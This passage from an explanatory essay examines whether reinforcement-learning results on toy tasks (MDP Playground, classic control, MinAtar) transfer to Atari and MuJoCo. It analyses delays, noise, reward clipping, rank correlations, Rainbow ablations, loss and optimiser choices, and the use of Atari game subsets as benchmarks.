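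With ε-greedy exploration, DQN stores the random action it took and learns what that action does. But the agent can't see when the wrapper swaps its action, so it attributes the result to the action it chose. The wrapper also keeps swapping actions for as long as the agent plays, while an experimenter can switch off ε-greedy exploration after training.

A simple test would be to have Rainbow itself make more random moves in an unchanged Space Invaders. If poor exploration was the problem, its score should rise there too. Repeating the original runs with more seeds would also be worthwhile, because with 12 agent-game pairs and five seeds each, a few improvements could easily be luck.

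### How clipping changes reward noise

The reward-noise wrapper adds a random number to the reward at every step, as in the toy task. On Atari, reward clipping interferes with this noise by limiting every reward to the range from −1 to 1. Castro notes that clipping hides information, because the agent cannot distinguish a reward of 1 from one of 1,000. Every reward in the default toy task is 1, so clipping would change nothing there unless the experimenter added noise.

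Ray's default reward clipping turns positive rewards into 1 and negative rewards into −1, and leaves zero unchanged. With noise added, hardly any reward is exactly zero. A step that should earn nothing might get a reward of 0.01, which Ray clips to 1, as large as a real reward.

The size of the noise then barely matters. A zero reward becomes 1 or −1 with equal probability whether the noise has a standard deviation of 0.01 or 1. In a sweep over noise levels, performance would drop sharply at the first non-zero level and then stay almost flat, and the experimenter might conclude that the agent cannot tolerate even tiny amounts of noise.

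Rajan and colleagues therefore changed the rule so that only rewards above 1 or below −1 are cut back to those limits. A noisy reward of 0.01 now stays at 0.01. But noise still has a different effect than in the toy task. In a game that awards 25 points at a time, a noisy reward of 24.9 or 25.1 becomes exactly 1, so small amounts of noise affect only the steps where the game awards no points.

After this change, DQN's and Rainbow's scores were in a very different range from their scores in the other experiments, while A3C's were not. This is puzzling because Atari rewards are whole numbers, which both rules treat the same way when there is no noise, turning 25 into 1 and leaving 0 alone. The runs at zero noise should therefore have matched those in the other experiments. One caption in the paper describes the limit as switched off, which would be a more natural explanation, since agents that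 learn from raw Atari rewards often behave very differently from those that learn from limited ones. Either way, the reward-noise scores are best compared only with each other.

Atari rewards are also much rarer than those in the toy task. Agents learned nothing on Atari with the noise levels from the toy task, so Rajan and colleagues used far smaller ones.

The noise may need to be much smaller in a game with sparse rewards than in the toy task, as a rough calculation shows. A perfect agent in the toy task earns 100 over 100 steps. Noise with a standard deviation of 1 per step adds up to a standard deviation of 10 over those steps, so the total reward is ten times the noise. In a game that gives a reward of 1 every 50 steps, the agent earns only 2 over the same period, a fifth of the noise. To restore the tenfold ratio, the experimenter would have to lower the standard deviation per step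 from 1 to 0.02.

With rescaled noise levels, Atari scores fell as noise increased, much as they did on the toy task. But the levels no longer match those in the toy task, so this result can't show whether Atari agents are more or less sensitive to reward noise than toy agents. It can show only that the trends have a similar direction or shape, which is why Rajan and colleagues compare the two with rank correlations.

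### Irrelevant features

The wrapper adds irrelevant features to a MuJoCo task by running a copy of the continuous toy task alongside it. At every step, it appends the position of the toy task's moving point to the agent's observation and discards the toy task's reward. The agent has to learn that these extra numbers don't matter.

In the toy task, the extra coordinates follow the same rules of motion as the relevant ones, so the agent can identify them only by their lack of effect on the reward. In HalfCheetah, they behave quite differently from joint angles and velocities. They also make up a smaller share of the input, since two extra coordinates double the size of the toy observation but add only about 12% to HalfCheetah's 17 numbers.

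Extra features lowered SAC's score on both tasks. On the toy task, SAC still reached the target, but the extra features made its episodes longer.

The range of the extra numbers might also explain the HalfCheetah result. By default, the point's coordinates run from −10 to 10, while many of the joint angles stay within about 1 of zero. Large inputs can dominate a neural network early in training, even if they are irrelevant. Scaling the extra features to match the others would test this explanation. Replacing them with constants would be another control, since it would remove the distraction but keep the network the same size.

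### A smaller action range

The action-range wrapper multiplies the largest and smallest allowed actions by a constant. If a motor accepts values from −1 to 1, a constant of 0.25 limits the agent to values from −0.25 to 0.25.

The action range limits how fast the point can move in the simplest toy task. In MuJoCo, it limits the force at each joint, and the resulting movement depends on the rest of the body. Rajan and colleagues still found a similar pattern in both, with scores peaking at an intermediate range. The effect was stronger on HalfCheetah than on the toy task. Some HalfCheetah results are missing because SAC's runs crashed at twice the default range and above, and DDPG's at four times the default and above.

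DDPG, TD3 and SAC all did best on Reacher with a quarter of the default range. In the early preprint, DDPG's scores on the toy task got worse only when the range exceeded its default of 1. Results on the toy task therefore suggested that the range was worth varying, but would not have helped to choose a value for Reacher.

Part of the gain on Reacher may come from a smaller action penalty rather than better control. At each step, Reacher subtracts the sum of the squared actions from the reward. Over a 50-step episode, an agent that picks both actions at random from the full range loses about 33 points to this penalty, while one restricted to a quarter of the range loses about 2. The difference is large because good agents finish only a few points below zero. Rajan and colleagues score agents by the area under the training curve, so early exploration affects the result. To separate the two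 effects, an experimenter could record how close the fingertip gets to the target and leave out the penalty.

### A shorter time unit

MuJoCo calculates a robot's motion in small frames, and the agent's action stays the same for several frames at a time. A HalfCheetah step normally lasts five frames of 0.01 seconds, or 0.05 seconds in total, according to the Farama Foundation's documentation page *Half Cheetah*.

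The time-unit wrapper changes the number of frames per step. Rajan and colleagues kept the length of a frame fixed, because changing it would alter how accurately MuJoCo calculates the motion. The shortest possible time unit on HalfCheetah is therefore one frame, a fifth of the default, and all others are whole multiples of it.

Shorter steps inflate the total reward in HalfCheetah, which rewards the agent for its speed at every step and subtracts a penalty for large actions. Suppose the cheetah runs at 4 metres per second. Ignoring the penalty, it earns 4 for one normal step of 0.05 seconds. If the same 0.05 seconds contain five steps, it earns 4 five times, or 20, for running at the same speed. The wrapper therefore multiplies each reward by 0.2, which brings the total back to 4. Rajan and colleagues apply the same kind of correction to Pusher and Reacher, and warn that other MuJoCo tasks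 may need their own corrections. The toy task needs no correction because its reward is based on distance, and the point covers less distance in a shorter step.

On HalfCheetah, all three agents did best with a time unit below the default, in some cases scoring twice as high. The paper describes this time unit as "0.4 smaller", which could mean two frames or three.

These agents had less simulated time to learn in, because every run lasted 3 million steps, which is about 42 hours at the default setting but only 17 to 25 hours with steps of two or three frames. All three agents also peaked below the default, which is unlikely to have happened by chance. But HalfCheetah has an infinite-speed bug, so it would be sensible to watch how the higher-scoring cheetahs run.

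As with action repeats, changing the time unit alters how far ahead the agent looks. With a discount factor of 0.99, the agent looks about 5 seconds ahead at the default setting but 1 second ahead with single-frame steps. Raising the discount factor to about 0.998 would restore the 5 seconds. Repeating the sweep with this adjustment would show how much of the effect comes from acting more often and how much from the shorter horizon. SAC would need another check because it adds a bonus for random behaviour at every step. If that bonus stays fixed while the wrapper multiplies rewards by 0.2, the bonus becomes five times as large relative to the reward.

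The time unit mattered less on Pusher, Reacher and the toy task than on HalfCheetah. Rajan and colleagues suggest that this is because fewer settings work in more complex tasks. The scoring may also contribute, since HalfCheetah has no cap on total reward, while the total in the toy task can't exceed the starting distance to the target. Once the agent usually reaches the target, a better setting can't raise the score much.

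The results for action range and time unit have different practical uses. An agent on standard Reacher could choose to use only a quarter of the allowed range, so a researcher could build in a preference for small actions as an inductive bias. An agent on standard HalfCheetah can repeat an action to make its steps longer, but it cannot act more often than the task allows. A score from shorter steps therefore belongs to a different task, and Rajan and colleagues advise against presenting such scores as records on the original benchmark.

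### Frame skip, frame stacking and lost lives

The time-unit wrapper works only on MuJoCo, but Atari has a similar setting called frame skip, the number of frames for which the game repeats each action. Castro measured the effect of frame skip on DQN in five games, with five seeds per setting. The effect was large, which shows that step length matters in games as well as in robot control.

Frame skip is hard to study separately from frame stacking, which sets how many recent observations the agent receives at once. The usual value for each is 4, so the agent's input covers about 16 frames, or roughly a quarter of a second. Reducing frame skip to 2 lets the agent act twice as often but also halves the period its input covers. Keeping that period the same would require a stack of 8, which makes the network's input larger.

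The life-loss setting, which also had a large effect in Castro's experiments, changes how the agent learns about danger without changing the game itself. If losing a life ends the episode, the agent learns that no more reward follows, which gives it a strong reason to stay alive. Otherwise, it has to learn how bad losing a life is from the lower rewards that come later.

These settings can interfere with the added difficulties, depending on the order of the wrappers. MDP Playground can combine its own wrapper with the standard Atari preprocessing from Gym or Ray. If the delay wrapper acts after four-frame skipping, a delay of 8 means eight of the agent's steps, or 32 frames. If it acts before, the delay is only eight frames, or two steps. Noise applied before frame skipping becomes more frequent per step, since a 10% chance of a swapped action on each frame gives a 34% chance of at least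 one swap in four frames.

Lost lives create a similar problem for delayed rewards. Suppose the agent's episode ends when it loses a life, but the delay wrapper waits for the whole game to end before delivering any leftover rewards. Rewards from the end of one life would then arrive at the start of the next, and the agent would credit them to its opening moves. A short test with a few scripted actions would catch this if it checks both the timing and the total of the rewards.

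### Testing a remedy on the complex task

Nearly all these results concern how sensitive agents are to difficulties such as delay or noise. They don't show that an inductive bias which helps with these difficulties on a toy task also helps on a complex one. The comparison of Rainbow with and without noisy networks covered both kinds of task, but it exposed a fault in one version of Ray and did not test a remedy for an added difficulty.

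RL Baselines3 Zoo, a collection of training tools, already includes the wrappers needed for such a test. One delays rewards, and another adds past observations and actions to what the agent sees. An experimenter could train TD3 on HalfCheetah with and without a four-step delay, in each case with and without a five-step history. If history reduced the drop in performance caused by the delay on both HalfCheetah and the toy task, that would be evidence that the remedy transfers.

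The collection also has a wrapper that hides velocities from the agent. This makes the robot's next movement harder to predict, whereas the hidden information in MDP Playground's toy tasks affects only the rewards. A history of past positions should help here too, because the agent can estimate a joint's speed from the change in its position. Comparing results with delayed rewards and with hidden velocities would show whether history helps in both cases or only with delayed rewards.

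## Measuring agreement between toy and complex results

Toy scores run from 0 to 100 and each Atari game has its own scale, so comparing the size of a drop in score between them makes little sense. Rajan and colleagues compare only how the levels rank by score. If DQN scores best with no delay and worst with a delay of 8 on both tasks, the trends agree on the best and worst levels, regardless of how far the scores fall.

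### Spearman's rank correlation

They measure this agreement with Spearman's rank correlation, a number from −1 to 1. The experimenter ranks the levels of a factor by the agent's score on the toy task, ranks them again by its score on the complex task, and takes the difference d between each level's two ranks. With n levels and no ties, the correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

A Spearman correlation of 1 means that the two rankings are identical, and −1 means that one is the reverse of the other. The statistic measures how consistently one quantity rises with another (SciPy manual, *Spearman correlation coefficient*), regardless of the shape of the curves.

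With five levels, the formula simplifies to 1 − Σd²/20. The appendix of the MDP Playground paper lists the correlations without the underlying scores, but with so few levels, readers can use a correlation to infer how the rankings differ. For DQN with delayed rewards on Space Invaders, the correlation is 0.9, or 1 − 2/20, so the squared differences add up to 2 and two levels with neighbouring ranks must have swapped places. For example, if the toy task ranks the delays 0, 1, 2, 4 and 8 as 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, Space Invaders might rank them 1, 3, 2, 4, 5, with two ranks each differing by 1.

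The table gives all 36 correlations. Each cell lists DQN, Rainbow and A3C in that order.

| Game | Delay | Transition noise | Reward noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 0.8, 0.4, 0.6 | 0.9, 0.7, 0.9 | 0.9, 0.9, 0.7 |
| Breakout | 0.0, 0.3, 0.8 | 1.0, 1.0, 0.9 | 0.8, 0.9, 0.9 |
| Qbert | 0.6, 0.4, 0.9 | 0.9, 0.9, 0.7 | 0.4, 0.5, 0.5 |
| Space Invaders | 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 | 0.9, 0.7, 0.9 | 0.9, 0.7, 0.7 |
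| Average | 0.617 | 0.867 | 0.733 |

The correlation is at least 0.7 in 27 of the 36 comparisons, positive in another eight, and zero in the last, DQN with delay on Breakout. All the weak results come from delay or from reward noise on Qbert.

Rajan and colleagues see the zero correlation as further support for their view that Breakout already contains long delays. But a delay built into the game should affect every agent that plays it, and A3C's correlation on Breakout is 0.8, higher than its 0.6 on Beam Rider. Rajan and colleagues also suggest that the trends for delay were noisier because many of the games involve repetitive play. This makes sense, since a late reward does less harm if it arrives while the agent is repeating the behavior that earned it.

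Some of the weak correlations could be due to having only five seeds. Suppose two neighbouring levels truly differ by 5 points and individual runs vary with a standard deviation of 20. With five seeds per level, the averages come out in the wrong order about 35% of the time, compared with about 4% with the toy task's 100 seeds. A low correlation is therefore poor evidence that the toy task and the game really disagree, especially where the factor has a small effect.

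### How much agreement would chance produce?

With only five levels, a correlation of 0.7 can fairly easily arise by chance. The delay sweep had five levels, and the p-values Rajan and colleagues report beside the correlations are consistent with five levels for both kinds of noise as well.

Five levels can be ordered in 120 ways. *A175929*, an entry in the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS), lists how many of these orders produce each sum of squared differences.

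| Correlation | Sum of squared differences | Orders | Chance of a correlation at least this high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 1 | 0.8% |
| 0.9 | 2 | 4 | 4.2% |
| 0.8 | 4 | 3 | 6.7% |
| 0.7 | 6 | 6 | 11.7% |

Of the 120 possible orders, 14 give a correlation of at least 0.7. If every order were equally likely, about 4 of the 36 comparisons would reach 0.7 by chance, far fewer than the 27 that Rajan and colleagues found. The exact threshold matters little, since 21 of the correlations are at least 0.8, compared with the two or three expected by chance.

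The 36 comparisons are not independent, however. They use only nine toy trends, one for each combination of agent and factor. Each trend appears in four comparisons, so one distorted by chance would affect all four. DQN and Rainbow are also closely related, so they may well react to a game in similar ways. Still, chance is a poor explanation for the overall result. Even with only nine independent comparisons, seven or more would reach 0.7 by chance only about once in 100,000 tries.

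The individual correlations are much less certain, and the printed p-values make them look stronger than they are. The p-values match a standard approximation that, according to SciPy's documentation, is accurate only for samples of more than 500 observations. For the two perfect correlations, the printed p-value is 10⁻²⁴, but the exact one is 2/120, or 0.017, because two of the 120 possible orders are that extreme in either direction. For a correlation of 0.9, the printed p-value is 0.037 and the exact one is 0.083. Of the 36 comparisons, 17 have printed p-values below 0.05, but only the two perfect correlations stay below 0.05 in an exact two-sided test. All 17 would stay below it in a one-sided test, which a researcher could use if they had predicted a positive correlation in advance.

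Correlations near the threshold can also shift when researchers repeat the toy runs. In an early preprint that covered only delay and transition noise on Atari, Rajan and colleagues found that 19 of 24 correlations were at least 0.7. The journal version used ten times as many toy seeds, and 18 of the 24 correlations for the same two factors met that threshold.

### Why the trends agree

Rajan and colleagues believe the trends agree because the algorithms don't use the structure of the environment. Q-learning corrects its estimates the same way in an environment with eight abstract states as in Qbert, so if a late reward causes it to credit the wrong action in one, the same will happen in the other. A neural network may help the agent recognise states, but it doesn't fix the faulty correction.

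This is a reasonable explanation for why a factor hurts on both toy and complex tasks. It does not imply that the factor will hurt equally on both, because the harm from the same rule can vary widely between environments, as it did with delay in Qbert and Breakout. The agents also differed between the two kinds of task, since Atari agents normally have convolutions and stacked frames, which build in assumptions about the environment.

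A simpler explanation is that adding difficulties usually makes tasks harder. Without running the toy task, someone could guess that more delay or noise always lowers the score, which would rank the five levels in order from 1 to 5. Whenever an agent's toy scores fall at every level, they give the same order, so the guess and the toy task have the same correlation with the Atari scores. Rajan and colleagues describe a gradual decline on the toy task for both kinds of noise, so much of the agreement in the table may have been predictable without a toy experiment.

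The toy task is more informative when its trend is not a steady decline. For example, agents do best at intermediate values of action range and time unit. Rajan and colleagues found that the toy results resembled the complex ones more closely for these continuous tasks than for Atari. They attribute this to more frequent rewards in continuous control and to lucky exploits in Atari. However, they calculated rank correlations only for Atari, so this judgment is based on comparing the charts.

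Rank correlation would also be a poor measure for these factors. Suppose an agent scores 60, 80, 100, 70 and 40 at five increasing action ranges on the toy task, and 80, 100, 70, 40 and 20 on a robot task. Both sets of scores rise and then fall, but the robot scores peak one level earlier. The rank correlation between them is only 0.5, while simply guessing that a larger range is always worse would give a correlation of 0.9 with the robot scores. It would be more useful to report whether both trends have a peak and how far apart the peaks are.

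Transition noise has the highest average correlation, but this agreement may mainly reflect how noise disrupts play, not how it affects learning, because noise also lowers the score of an agent that has stopped learning. An experimenter could check this by training an agent without noise, switching off learning and testing it at each noise level. If its scores fell as much as those of the agents trained with noise, disrupted play could explain nearly all of the drop.

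The average correlations for delay (0.617) and reward noise (0.733) are lower than the 0.867 for transition noise, but they are more informative about how the algorithms learn. On Atari, neither delay nor reward noise changes the average score of a fixed policy, so any consistent drop in score must come from what the agent learned.

### Perfect correlations can hide a reversal

A high correlation shows that an agent is sensitive to a factor on both tasks, but it is very weak evidence of which of two agents, or which inductive bias, handles that factor better. The invented scores below show how badly a researcher could misjudge agents or biases by using the correlation to compare them.

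| Invented scores | No added difficulty | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A, toy task | 100 | 90 | 80 | 70 | 60 |
| Agent B, toy task | 95 | 70 | 50 | 30 | 10 |
| Agent A, complex task | 50 | 20 | 10 | 5 | 2 |
| Agent B, complex task | 60 | 55 | 50 | 45 | 40 |

Both agents get worse at every level of both tasks, so both correlations are exactly 1. A is much more robust on the toy task, where it keeps 60% of its score at the highest level and B keeps about 11%. But on the complex task, A keeps 4% and B keeps 67%. If A were B with an extra component for handling this difficulty, the component would raise the score by 50 points at the highest level of the toy task and lower it by 38 points on the complex one.

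Something similar may have happened with Rainbow. In the early preprint, Rajan and colleagues found that Rainbow was somewhat more robust to delay than DQN on the toy task, and that both were more robust than A3C. But in the Atari experiments, the largest drop under delay was Rainbow's on Qbert. This doesn't prove a reversal, because an agent that starts with a higher score can lose more points while keeping the same share of its score. The Atari runs also used the newer version of Ray, in which Rainbow's noisy networks were faulty. Even so, the toy result would have misled anyone who chose Rainbow for Qbert expecting it to handle delay well.

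The correlations also don't measure the size of an effect, because a small, steady decline gives a higher correlation than a large, erratic one. Delay lowered scores more in Qbert than in Space Invaders, but the average correlation for delay is lower in Qbert (0.63) than in Space Invaders (0.87).

### Stronger tests of transfer

To show that an inductive bias transfers, a researcher has to compare agents on both the toy task and the complex one, ideally agents that differ in only one component. Each test below is stricter than the one before.

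#### Does the component help on both tasks?

On both tasks, the component should reduce the drop caused by the difficulty. In the invented example, A's component fails this test. PopArt, the method for rescaling returns, passed a version of it in experiments by Hessel and colleagues.

Passing on one game is weak evidence, since a useless component has a 50% chance of appearing to help. If the results are independent, its chance of appearing to help in all four games is one in 16. Passing also doesn't rule out that a different component would do better, as reward clipping did on Atari.

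#### Do the agents come in the same order?

With three or more agents, a researcher can check whether their order from most to least robust is the same on the toy task and the complex one. It makes sense to rank the agents by the share of their original score that they keep, because raw scores also reflect general ability. Three agents can come in six orders, so random rankings would match on one game with a probability of one in six. Rajan and colleagues already have the scores for such a test, because they ran DQN, Rainbow and A3C on both kinds of task.

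A toy task can't be expected to match the ranking of agents on every Atari game, because the games often rank players differently. *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (2026) used published scores on 57 Atari games for eight players, including a human expert and one that moved at random. It compared the ranking on each game with a consensus ranking, chosen to differ as little as possible from the rankings on all the games. On 15 of the games, at least eight of the 28 pairs of players were in the opposite order from the consensus. A fair standard for a toy task is therefore how well one Atari game predicts the ranking on another. A toy task that does about as well is useful because it takes less compute to run.

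*Toybox* is a set of rebuilt Atari games that experimenters can modify. *Toybox* (2019) reports training ten copies of each agent on the rebuilt games and on the originals, and finding that the agents ranked roughly the same on both. This is encouraging for controlled experiments in something close to a real game. But the rebuilt games were meant to reproduce the originals, so agreement is much less surprising than agreement between Qbert and a task with eight states. The comparison also used the games without added difficulties, so it does not test whether the agents are equally robust in both versions.

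#### Is the benefit about as large?

A component may help on both tasks but make too little difference on the complex one to be worth using. Raw points aren't comparable between the tasks, so the researcher could instead calculate what share of the drop in score the component removes. If delay lowers an agent's score by 50 points without a history and by 10 with one, the history removes 80% of the drop. If delay lowers the score in a complex game by 2,000 points without a history and by 1,500 with one, the history removes only 25%.

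*Atari-5* (2022), which proposes a set of five games to stand in for the full Atari suite, gives some reason to prefer relative measures. The paper examined how the results of a published comparison of four algorithms would have changed with only those five games. The median scores would have differed by 18.9%, but the scores relative to Rainbow, the best performer, by only 6.7%. This is one case study, and all five games come from the suite they are meant to represent, so a toy task will probably do worse on both measures.

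Matching the levels is harder, because a delay of 4 steps may be severe in the toy task and trivial in Breakout. A difference in the component's benefit could then reflect a difference in difficulty. One solution is to choose the levels by their effect on the agent without the component. For example, the researcher could find the delay that halves that agent's score on each task, then test the component at those two delays. If no practical delay halves the score in a game, delay isn't much of a problem there for the component to solve.

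#### Did the researcher predict the result?

All these comparisons are much more convincing if the researcher writes down the expected result before running the complex task. With several games, agents, levels and ways of scoring to choose from, it is easy to find some agreement afterwards and explain away the exceptions.

A useful prediction should be specific enough to be proven wrong. For example, suppose that on the toy task, a history of nine observations removes most of the performance drop caused by delaying rewards by eight steps. A researcher might predict that giving DQN nine frames instead of four will remove at least half of the drop from the same delay in Qbert, but make little difference in Breakout. Before running the test, the researcher should also fix the number of seeds and the scoring method, and state what would count against the claim. If nine frames helped just as much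 without any delay, the result would not support the claim that the history helps with delayed rewards.

This experiment would test an inductive bias directly, and it needs two agents, two delays and two games. With 20 seeds for each combination, it would take 160 runs, or about 640 CPU days at four days per run. That is less than a fifth of the roughly 3,600 CPU days used to produce the Atari results for the 36 correlations.

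## Whether algorithm choices made on small tasks hold on large ones

Rainbow is a good test of whether small tasks can guide the choice of an algorithm. One team chose its design in 2018 by comparing options on 57 Atari games. In *Revisiting Rainbow*, Obando-Ceron and Castro (2021) repeated the comparison on small tasks to see whether the original team would have reached the same conclusions without Atari.

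### Rainbow on nine small tasks

Each of Rainbow's six additions to DQN came from a separate paper.

| Addition | What it changes |
|---|---|
| Double Q-learning | One copy of the network picks the best next action and the other estimates its value, which reduces overestimation |
| Prioritised replay | The agent trains more often on past steps where its prediction error was large |
| Duelling networks | The network estimates the value of a state separately from the advantage of each action |
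| Multi-step learning | The learning target includes the actual rewards from several steps (three in Rainbow) instead of one |
| Distributional learning | The network estimates a probability for each of 51 possible returns instead of only the average return |
| Noisy networks | Adjustable noise in the weights replaces ε-greedy exploration |

Obando-Ceron and Castro added each of these to DQN on its own and removed each from the full Rainbow. Including plain DQN and full Rainbow, they trained 14 agents on four classic control tasks: CartPole, Mountain Car, Acrobot (swinging up a two-part pendulum) and LunarLander (landing a small spacecraft). They also trained them on the five MinAtar games. They used 100 runs for each control task and 10 for each MinAtar game.

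"Revisiting Rainbow" estimates that producing the evidence for Rainbow took about 34,200 GPU hours. This covers five runs of one agent on 57 games, at five days per run. The table applies the paper's run times to all 14 agents and leaves out tuning.

| Tasks | Time per run | Runs per agent and task | Total for 14 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four control tasks | 10 to 30 minutes on a CPU | 100 | 1,400 CPU hours |
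| Five MinAtar games | About 12 hours on a GPU | 10 | 8,400 GPU hours |
| 57 Atari games | About 5 days on a GPU | 5 | 479,000 GPU hours |

*Atari-5* estimates that a Rainbow run takes ten GPU days per game, which would double the total GPU time for Atari. Even the MinAtar runs would take almost a year on a single GPU, so of the two small suites, only the control tasks need little compute.

As on Atari, the effect of each addition varied from task to task, but an agent with all six was the best general choice.

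On the control tasks, part of Rainbow's advantage over DQN may come from its settings. Under the published settings, Rainbow updates its network every two steps and DQN every four, so Rainbow gets twice as many updates from the same experience. On MinAtar both agents update every four steps, which makes that comparison fairer.

There is also a selection effect, because the Rainbow team picked these six additions after each had already improved results on Atari. The experiment on small tasks therefore included no ideas that had failed on Atari. It is encouraging that the six also work together on small tasks, but someone who wants to screen new ideas there also needs to know whether the bad ones would fail.

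### Where the small tasks disagreed with Atari

Distributional learning was the clearest exception. Adding it to DQN sometimes lowered performance, as on Acrobot and the MinAtar version of Freeway, and removing it from Rainbow sometimes raised performance, as on Mountain Car and Seaquest. The Atari study had not found this. On LunarLander, though, agents seemed to need distributional learning to do well.

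On Freeway, adding distributional learning to DQN alone made performance worse, yet Obando-Ceron and Castro list it as the most helpful part of Rainbow on that game. A researcher who tested it only on DQN would have wrongly left it out of the full agent.

The evidence is stronger for the control tasks, such as Acrobot and Mountain Car, than for MinAtar games such as Freeway and Seaquest. Obando-Ceron and Castro first ran the control tasks with 10 seeds, found the confidence intervals too wide to support a conclusion, and increased the number to 100, but they used only 10 seeds for MinAtar.

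The range of returns chosen for distributional learning might also explain the poor result on Acrobot. The method needs a fixed list of possible returns, and on the control tasks the list went up to 200. If it also went down to −200, its 51 values were 8 points apart. An Acrobot agent loses 1 point per step, and with a discount factor of 0.99 its return can't fall below −100, so only about 13 of the 51 values would have been useful. Repeating the runs with a narrower range would show whether distributional learning itself was the problem.

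Results also differed between the two sets of small tasks. Obando-Ceron and Castro tried two newer ways of representing the distribution of returns, quantile regression and implicit quantile networks (IQN), in place of Rainbow's fixed list. The original Rainbow beat both variants on the control tasks, but both tended to beat it on MinAtar, except on Freeway. Obando-Ceron and Castro suggest that the quantile methods benefit more from convolutional layers, which only the MinAtar agents had. But the MinAtar agents also used smaller batches and a lower learning rate, which could also explain the difference. Training the MinAtar agents with and without convolutional layers would be a more direct test.

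A researcher who had screened Munchausen reinforcement learning on CartPole and Acrobot would probably have dropped it, even though it works well on Atari. The method adds to each reward a term that depends on how probable the agent's policy made the chosen action. On Atari, adding it to DQN gave better results than distributional learning did, and adding it to IQN set a new record. On the control tasks it barely helped either agent, and on MinAtar it helped DQN but not IQN.

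### Squared error, from CartPole to 60 Atari games

The most useful result in *Revisiting Rainbow* concerns a detail that most researchers had stopped questioning. At each update, Q-learning compares its current estimate with a target, and a loss function turns the error e between them into a penalty. The simplest choice is the squared error, ½e². DQN normally uses the Huber loss, which is the same for small errors but grows more slowly for large ones:

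Huber loss = ½e² if |e| ≤ δ, otherwise δ|e| − ½δ²

The Huber loss is meant to stop a few extreme errors from dominating training. With δ = 1, it gives an error of 0.5 the same penalty as squared error does, 0.125. For an error of 10, the penalty is 9.5 instead of 50, and the gradient with respect to the network's weights is a tenth as large.

Prompted by anecdotal evidence, Obando-Ceron and Castro tried squared error on their nine small tasks. DQN did much better with it on all nine, and sometimes beat the full Rainbow. Because they had used the Adam optimiser, while the original DQN used the older RMSProp, they then compared both losses under both optimisers. Adam with squared error worked best on the small tasks, and they repeated the comparison on 60 Atari games, with five runs each.

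Adam with squared error was also the best of the four combinations on Atari, where it beat the traditional combination of RMSProp and Huber loss on the great majority of games. With RMSProp, however, Huber loss tended to do better than squared error.

The finding therefore transferred to Atari, but only when the loss and the optimiser were changed together. A researcher who saw that squared error was better on CartPole and changed only the loss in the original DQN code would probably have made DQN worse on Atari. An experiment that varies only the loss cannot reveal this interaction with the optimiser. Castro, looking back on this work in 2025, credits the improvement in DQN to the switch from RMSProp to Adam and does not mention the loss.

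At five days per run, the 1,200 Atari runs would take about 6,000 GPU days. It took little computation on the small tasks to notice that the standard loss might be a poor choice, but confirming this took more than four times the computation estimated for Rainbow. If five games could represent all 60, testing only those five would have taken about 500 GPU days.

### Rankings change between sets of Atari games

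Castro's comparison of DQN with Rainbow shows that the ranking of two agents can change with the choice of games, even though he used a robust average. He scored both agents by the interquartile mean, which drops the best and worst quarter of the scores and averages the rest. The scores were human-normalised, so that random play counts as 0 and a human tester's score as 1. Most researchers in the field consider Rainbow the better agent, but DQN can score higher on some small subsets of games.

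He recommends tuning on one set of games and evaluating on another, a practice he says has become less common. He also recommends reporting results for each game instead of relying on an average.

*Atari-5* gives more support for using subsets, provided that researchers choose them carefully. It uses published scores for 62 algorithms. For every possible set of five games, it fits a formula that predicts an algorithm's median score on all 57 games, then keeps the set with the smallest error on algorithms left out of the fit. The selected games were Battle Zone, Double Dunk, Name This Game, Phoenix and Qbert, which predict the median to within about 10%.

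| Games | Typical error in the predicted median |
|---|---|
| Name This Game alone | 27% |
| The five chosen games | 10% |
| Ten chosen games | 7% |
| The seven games in the first DQN paper | 39% |

A single well-chosen game therefore predicted overall Atari scores better than the seven games used in the first DQN paper. All four games in Rajan and colleagues' experiments are among those seven. This doesn't refute anything in *MDP Playground*, because *Atari-5* didn't measure how well games predict an agent's response to delay or noise. But it suggests caution about treating the four games as representative of Atari in general.

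An error of 10% matters little when algorithms' scores are far apart, but it can reverse the order of close competitors. MuZero's median is 2,041 and Rainbow's is 227, so the five-game estimates easily put them in the right order. IQN's median of 237 is slightly above Rainbow's, but the five-game estimates are 215 for IQN and 225 for Rainbow. In a later paper's case study, IQN led C51 (DQN with distributional learning) by 129 to 109, but the five-game estimates were 95 for IQN and 96 for C51.

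The size of the gap between the algorithms being compared largely reconciles *Atari-5* with Castro. Most of the agreement between games comes from the huge differences between weak and strong algorithms, because an algorithm that is ten times better tends to be better in nearly every game. Experiments on inductive biases usually compare an agent with a slightly modified version of itself, and in these comparisons the choice of games can determine which version scores higher.

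Scores on the five games poorly predict scores on games that are hard to explore, where many algorithms do no better than random play. Algorithms that score well on Alien, Frostbite, Ms. Pacman or River Raid also tend to score worse on Skiing, with correlations of about −0.5. *Atari-5* notes that Skiing gives the whole score at the end of the episode, and that an agent can easily learn to race downhill and ignore the penalties for missed gates. Improving an agent's score on Ms. Pacman would be poor evidence that it can handle such a delayed reward.

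### Tuned settings and the length of training

Settings that suit an algorithm at one length of training may be wrong at another, and this can change how it compares with other algorithms. The usual Atari benchmark lasts 200 million frames, or about 38 days of continuous play. In 2019 the team that introduced a method called SimPLe proposed a much shorter benchmark, with 26 games and just under two hours of play on each, and showed that SimPLe beat Rainbow on it. Another team then retuned Rainbow for the short benchmark without changing the algorithm, and it beat SimPLe. Among other changes, they updated the network at every step instead of every fourth, and used learning targets that spanned 10 steps instead of three.

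Obando-Ceron, Araújo and colleagues (2024), in *On the consistency of hyper-parameter selection in value-based deep reinforcement learning*, studied how common this problem is. They varied 12 hyperparameters in two agents, the retuned Rainbow and a variant of DQN, on all 26 games. They ran five seeds at each setting and trained for either 100,000 or 10 million agent steps, for a total of about 108,000 runs.

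They conclude that the best settings mostly carry over from one agent to the other, but mostly not from short training to long, and not between games. To measure this, they rank the values of a hyperparameter by final score in each situation and record how far each value's rank moves between situations. The consistency score is the average movement as a share of the largest possible one, so 0 means that the ranking never changes. For example, if three batch sizes rank 1, 2, 3 in one game and 3, 2, 1 in another, their ranks move by 2, 0 and 2 places out of a possible 2, which gives a score of (1 + 0 + 1)/3, or 0.67.

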